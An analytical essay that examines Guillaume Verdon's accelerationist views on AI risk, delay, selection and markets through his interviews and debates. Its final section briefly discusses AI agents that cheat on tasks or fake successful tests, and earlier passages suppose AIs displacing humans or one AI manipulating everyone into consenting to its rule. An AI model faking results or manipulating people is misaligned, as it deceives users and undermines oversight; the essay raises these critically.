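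Effective altruists often start from concern for future people too, but many of them reach the opposite conclusion to Verdon's. Suppose a civilization that survives this century would last a billion years with a steady population. A ten-year delay would then take away one hundred-millionth of its future. If the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about one in a hundred million, it would be worth it for the future people Verdon wants to protect.

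Verdon avoided this comparison by contrasting AI with a "hard cutoff", in which nobody ever builds the technology (00:56:14). That would indeed deprive future people of a great deal. When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground, Verdon answered that the market "will exhibit caution" by itself (00:57:06). He could also object that a temporary delay tends to become permanent, or that it wouldn't reduce the risk. Those would be disagreements about the effects of delay between people who agree that future lives matter.

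He also shares the fear of tyranny. In his "darkest timeline", a few companies and the government control AI and convince the public that it never existed (01:02:25). But he doesn't object to unequal power in general. He said "I'm for billionaires", a remark that Fortune picked out, and compared wealth to proof-of-stake voting, in which people who hold more of a cryptocurrency get more say in running its network. He argued that people who have invested well have shown that they should have more to invest (02:03:33).

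Verdon opposes power that no rival can challenge, such as a "government backed AI cartel" (00:39:47). He thinks safety advocates who want a regulator to restrain the largest companies would create such power, because he expects those companies to write the rules. The advocates may think they are preventing it.

### His forecasts about AI

Verdon doubted there would be a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that one developer leaves everyone else behind. He expected "one big exponential" rather than a "hyperbolic singularity" (00:42:35). Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if a capability doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within two years.

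He argued from nearly ten years of applying AI to matter that controlling things at very small scales is much harder than pessimists assume, because an AI first needs many costly measurements or simulations (02:25:09). This is a fair argument against an overnight jump, but steady exponential growth can also be too fast for institutions to handle, even if it never becomes hyperbolic. A capability that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years.

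He also expected markets to make AI safe. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will therefore avoid unreliable products (00:36:57). Fridman read him four proposals from a report by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. One was liability for harm, which Verdon had just endorsed. He thought independent auditors would appear without a law requiring them, and he called it arbitrary to reserve a third of AI research money for safety (00:39:47). He and the researchers both want reliable AI, but they disagree about whether companies will produce it without being forced to.

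Liability becomes less effective as the possible harm grows, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $100 million, so that is about the most it would pay to remove the risk. Nobody could sue after human extinction, the outcome safety advocates fear most.

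### His refusal to give a p(doom)

When Fridman asked for his p(doom), Verdon declined to give one. He called it "a very sloppy calculation" and said that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures (00:58:16). He also argued that the world is chaotic, so small errors in what we know grow exponentially (00:59:40). For example, a 0.1% error that doubles every month grows to about 100% after ten months.

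Yet he had told Fridman earlier that, according to physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically" (00:14:58). The two claims aren't necessarily inconsistent, because chaos can make details unpredictable while averages stay predictable. For example, we can forecast that July in Montreal will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather there on a particular day next July.

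Safety advocates can use the same defense. A p(doom) covers a broad class of outcomes, and people can estimate it without predicting the exact order of events. To keep his own forecast and dismiss theirs, Verdon would have to show that human survival is harder to predict than the growth of civilization, as one day's weather is harder to predict than the seasons. He said only that the laws of physics are "the only prior we have".

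He didn't keep to that rule himself. Citing history, he said tyranny had a "much higher likelihood" than the disasters pessimists imagine (01:03:23). He also said that he asks pessimists to describe a chain of events that ends in doom and give each step a probability, and that he usually finds a very unlikely step. But an outcome can be fairly likely even when every route to it is unlikely. If there are 1,000 separate routes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is 10%. Verdon had made much the same point a few minutes earlier, when he said a proper estimate has to cover all possible futures, not just those that come to mind.

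Verdon thinks people who control AI are more dangerous than AI that nobody controls. He doesn't quantify either risk, and his belief in hyperstition gave him a reason not to.

### Whether selection would keep humans

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Verdon that AI development is a kind of evolution, and this worries him. In Fridman's summary, Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors AIs over humans and that this could lead to human extinction (00:53:54). Fridman added that AI systems may have no need for us.

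Verdon replied that, for now, people select which AIs get run. Companies run the ones that customers find useful (00:54:36), so AIs should become more helpful over time, just as people turned wolves into dogs (00:55:01). He added that humans and AI are powerful together, and it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would displace that combination.

Breeding works as long as the breeders decide which animals reproduce. People might lose that control once AIs run companies and buy from one another. Suppose companies with people in charge grow 5% a year and companies run entirely by AI grow 10%. If the two groups start at the same size, the AI-run companies will be about ten times as large after 50 years, even if no AI intends to harm anyone.

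Verdon's theory makes this harder for him to dismiss. He had said shortly before that we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth" (00:53:10). On that view, people belong in the future only while they add to growth. If they slow it down, the same market that selected for helpful AIs would select for companies that do without people.

Fridman had also asked him whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans (00:50:13). Verdon said that "we may dilute ourselves", with AI doing much of the work, but that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside AI that has no biological basis. He expected people to adopt AI "out of our own self-interest", which suggests that he wanted people to be there to enjoy the results. Nora would have given the same forecast and added that replacement would be a disaster. Verdon didn't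 call replacement a disaster, but he didn't say he would accept it either.

Verdon was more open about himself. When Fridman asked whether he was attached to his own body and mind, he said no and added that there would be "better versions of myself in the future", perhaps as genetic or other "forks" (02:48:38). People can feel that way about themselves and still want humanity to go on. Fridman didn't ask whether Verdon felt the same about the species.

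## How Verdon answered his critics from 2024 to 2026

Fridman often let Verdon's indirect answers stand, but later opponents pressed him harder. In early 2024 Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for nearly three hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). Leahy wanted Verdon to name a terminal goal, something he wants for its own sake, so that they could test it.

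### Leahy and the terminal goal

Leahy began by asking whether society should ever ban a technology. Verdon took a while to answer but agreed that some bans might be right. His answer doesn't settle what he values. Even someone who cared only about growth would ban a device that kills everyone, because it would also end growth.

Leahy later said that e/acc was evidently not about maximizing entropy. Verdon agreed and said it was about maximizing free energy. These goals differ, since a forest fire raises entropy but uses up free energy. But maximizing free energy is also an odd goal, because a civilization trying to hold as much of it as possible would stop burning fuel.

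Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum. Physicists think empty space may be a false vacuum, meaning that it is not in its lowest energy state, like a ball resting in a dip partway down a hill. If a bubble of lower-energy space formed, it would spread at almost the speed of light, releasing enormous energy and destroying everything it reached.

Verdon came close to giving a good reply to this in July 2026, when he told Steve Hsu on Manifold that the Kardashev scale measures the free energy a civilization captures and uses for its "sustenance and growth". Nobody would capture or use the energy from a vacuum collapse, so it wouldn't count. But on this view energy matters only because a civilization uses it, and Verdon still has to say what makes a civilization worth having.

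One reviewer of the debate thought Verdon switched between moderate views, which the reviewer found mostly reasonable, and much more extreme claims, often within a minute or two. The reviewer also noted that Verdon briefly conceded that growth and free energy weren't his only terminal values. This is direct evidence against reading him as a pure growth maximizer, though it doesn't show what else he values or how much.

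Another viewer criticized Leahy for getting Verdon to state a goal and then pushing it to an absurd extreme. The viewer argued that almost any goal fails that test, since even someone who wants to stop AI could do so by exterminating humanity. A defender of Leahy answered that stopping AI is only a means to something else, and that safety advocates expect a powerful AI to push its goals to extremes.

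Leahy's test is fair when someone proposes to maximize a single quantity, as Verdon sometimes does. On Manifold he advised young people to follow the "Kardashev gradient", meaning they should choose whatever action does most to move civilization up the Kardashev scale. The test is less fair to Verdon when he is more moderate, because he could then treat growth as one good among several and stop pursuing it when it threatened the others.

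### Friendship and rolling the dice

Leahy said that he valued things like friendship, happiness and puppies. Verdon asked why he valued friendship and suggested that evolution had built it into humans. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". Verdon may only have been explaining where the value came from, and he may well be right. But evolution presumably also explains why people like growth, so the explanation gives no reason to prefer growth to friendship.

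He took the idea further with Hsu, describing pleasure and pain as a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely a creature is to persist. A break-up hurts, he said, because it lowers your chances of passing on your genes or ideas. He therefore wants to aim at persistence directly. However, couples who use contraception still want the love and sex that evolution gave them a taste for, even though they aren't passing on any genes, and few of them think they are making a mistake.

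Leahy made his main argument about AI late in the debate. He said developing powerful technology without a plan is like rolling a die over and over without removing its bad faces, so eventually one roll kills everyone. If each roll carries a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 100 rolls is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But if people learn enough from each roll to halve the risk of the next, they have about a 98% chance of surviving however many times they roll.

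Verdon agreed that institutions should improve but said it was far too early to act. Leahy asked how he would know when it was time, and Verdon answered only that it wasn't time yet. They disagree here about how soon the danger will arrive and how much warning people will get. Nora, who cares only whether people thrive, could take Verdon's side if she expected clear warnings. But she would need to know what would count as a warning, and Verdon didn't say.

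### Vitalik Buterin and d/acc

After the Leahy debate, Verdon kept arguing for spreading control of AI. In *Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?*, from December 2024, he discussed the idea with the magazine Reason. In 2026 he told the filmmaker John Greer, who also questioned him on Manifold, that people need a right to own computing power, as Americans have a right to own guns, so that no government or company can monopolize it. He doesn't expect everyone to have a supercomputer in the basement, but he wants to narrow the gap between citizens and institutions.

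Vitalik Buterin shares much of this worry. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of an essay on his d/acc proposal, Buterin (2025) says society should speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than those that help them do harm, and favor technologies that spread power over those that let a small elite decide what is right for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and cryptography that lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing their identity. He wants a society like democratic Switzerland rather than a feudal land of lords and castles.

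Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin on 25 March 2026. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration or it is beyond human control. A crypto news article, *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, reports that Verdon saw broad, competitive acceleration as the best way to counter monopoly. The article doesn't quote him, but this view fits what he told Hsu, that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities" between whoever has the strongest AI and everyone else.

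Whether acceleration closes that gap depends partly on the shape of growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose one company starts with a capability of 1 and a rival with 1.1, and each company's yearly growth rate is always a tenth of its current capability. Capability after t years is then

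x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t/10)

where x₀ is the starting value. After nine years the first company has reached 10 and its rival 110, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Verdon told Fridman that he expected ordinary exponential growth, and his case for speed as a cure for monopoly leans heavily on that forecast.

His slogan also weakens his case. On the podcast *The Last Invention* he said that society must "accelerate or die, and those are our choices". If those who go faster leave the rest behind, as the slogan implies, acceleration creates gaps unless something spreads the gains. Verdon's answer is open source and more competing laboratories. That is a way of steering technology, and it is not very far from the decentralizing half of d/acc.

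### Whether to slow AI down

Coinlive reports that Buterin told Verdon it would be safer for artificial general intelligence to arrive in eight years than in four. Buterin thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, though he wasn't sure humanity could choose to slow down.

A rough calculation shows how someone who values the benefits of AI could hold both views. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a four-year delay would mean 240 million deaths, equal to 3% of the 8 billion people alive. On a count of only those 8 billion people, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than three percentage points. A 400-year delay would mean 24 billion deaths, more than the 8 billion that certain extinction would cause on this count.

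Greer asked Verdon on Manifold whether he would want China to pause too if the United States did. Verdon replied that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause". He was objecting that a pause wouldn't work. Someone who shared all of Buterin's goals could make the same objection, and Buterin has a similar doubt. Greer didn't ask whether Verdon would support a pause that both countries kept.

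Verdon also told him that he used to be for "pure decentralization" but now thinks "a balance is important". He would let a central body make a few broad decisions, much as the US Federal Reserve sets interest rates and leaves the rest to companies. This is a real change in his theory of government, but it hasn't changed his advice much. He said some regulation of AI might be acceptable one day, but that for now "no regulation is best", which is close to what he told Leahy two years earlier.

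### The objection from the ape

Buterin and Verdon also discussed autonomous agents and artificial life, and Hsu later asked Verdon directly about the value of such life. Hsu is sympathetic to e/acc, but he put the safety advocates' objection bluntly. He said that someone attached to the human body might believe that if humans disappeared, nothing that replaced them could make up for it, however much better it was.

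Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution favors creatures that want their own genes and ideas to survive. But he thought people should step back and see every tribe and culture as competing to persist. All of them are made of the same lifelike matter, which he called "extremely rare" and "extremely precious". He wanted a "substrate-agnostic morality" that would cover machines too, and he was interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines as well as machines with people.

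He then described several possible futures. Humans could stay as they are and gradually die out, change their own genes quickly, or merge with machines. There would also be machines "completely unanchored from humans". He expected all of these to happen and said, "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening." This was more direct than any answer he gave Fridman. Being at peace with something you think is inevitable is weaker than wanting it, but Nora wouldn't be at peace with a future that might not include people.

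Later Hsu described aliens who judge a civilization by how much of its star's energy it captures, and said this was "quite a different goal" from human happiness. He asked whether that fairly described e/acc's goal, and Verdon replied, "Yeah, totally," adding that "it doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind." Three years earlier, when Andreessen described e/acc in terms of human welfare, Verdon had told him, "Nailed it." Verdon tends to agree with friendly summaries, so both answers are weaker evidence of his values than what he says unprompted.

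Near the end, and without a leading question, he said that more intelligence for civilization is "the ultimate good". He explained that total intelligence is the power a civilization uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This improves on the energy score he gave Fridman, because an efficient chip now counts as progress. He hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, which by this formula would raise total intelligence as much as using 10,000 times more power, equivalent to a rise of 0.4 on the Kardashev scale. The new measure still doesn't include whether the intelligence is conscious or whether anyone is happy.

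That same month the pseudonymous AI commentator roon raised another problem, that one replicator could take nearly all the energy. A galaxy full of copies of a single machine could score as well as one with a million different civilizations. Verdon could answer that uniform systems are fragile, like a field planted with one variety of potato, and he argued to Hsu at length that variety lets a system survive change. But this is a forecast, and a clever enough replicator might keep just enough variety to survive.

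His reaction to a similar case suggests that he wouldn't rely on the forecast alone. He described a world government whose single AI manipulates everyone into consenting to its rule, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." He predicted that such a world would stagnate and might eventually fall to an asteroid, but he also said "it's no way to live". Someone who cared only about persistence or total intelligence would judge the regime by how long it would last and how intelligent its AI was. Verdon seems to value freedom for its own sake, even though he doesn't mention it in his physics.

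Similarly, Verdon told Hsu that suffering isn't "an objective thing" in physics, yet he gives preventing "unnecessary suffering" as a reason to oppose his critics' plans.

### Inheriting values or evolving them

Many safety advocates hold an objection that is harder to dismiss than Hsu's ape objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the field, set it out in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that whoever inherits the future doesn't need a human body but must have human values in detail, because leaving out even one value could ruin the result. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

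Verdon and Yudkowsky could both welcome a civilization of digital minds, but they disagree about how those minds would come to have good values. Yudkowsky thinks people have to pass their values on deliberately, while Verdon mostly trusts competition to produce good ones.

Competition only partly solves the boredom problem. Verdon could say that minds that stop exploring lose to minds that don't, but a machine could beat its rivals while spending 1% of its time looking for better methods and the other 99% repeating itself. Selection keeps a trait only as far as it helps in competition. Ants, for example, cooperate extremely well but, as far as anyone knows, don't form friendships.

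Verdon's stronger objection to designing values into AI is that somebody has to choose them. He warned Greer about AIs controlled by a committee that builds its own assumptions into them. He also pointed out that humans would keep changing even without machines, so it isn't clear what preserving humanity as it is now would mean. Yudkowsky allows for moral change but argues that the standard for calling a change an improvement also has to come from human values. His argument answers the point about change better than the objection about who chooses, because it leaves open whose values to start from.

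Verdon himself doesn't always prefer selection. Talking about Mars, he said settlers could adapt by having huge numbers of children, of whom "only a very select few survive", or people could engineer humans to suit the planet. He favored engineering because selection would mean most of the children suffer and die. Yudkowsky could make the same argument against selection among civilizations, since everyone alive may be among the losers.

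Much of their disagreement is therefore about what selection produces, but some of it would remain even if they agreed on that. If competition led to brilliant, conscious, long-lasting minds with no friendships and no sense of fun, Yudkowsky would think almost everything of value had been lost, but that future would be a great success by the measure Verdon gave Hsu.

### Whether markets select for reliable AI

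Verdon's trust in selection extends to ordinary products. In 2023 he told Fridman that customers would avoid unreliable AI and that markets would therefore make it safer. Checking this forecast would require evidence about whether customers leave unreliable AI products, in addition to measurements of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks.

In an invented example, one model cheats in 1% of its runs, another cheats in 60%, and each does half the work, so the average cheating rate is 30.5%. If customers moved until the worse model did only a tenth of the work, the average would fall to 6.9% without either model changing. A proper test of the forecast would have to track cheating rates and market shares over several years.

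Customers can also punish only the cheating they notice. An agent that fakes a successful test looks more useful than one that admits it failed, so a market without outside checks could reward the agents that deceive best. Independent auditors would make this less likely. Verdon expects them to appear without a law requiring them, and his forecast depends on this. But even if customers punished every cheating agent, they could do so only after a failure, and only if they had survived it.
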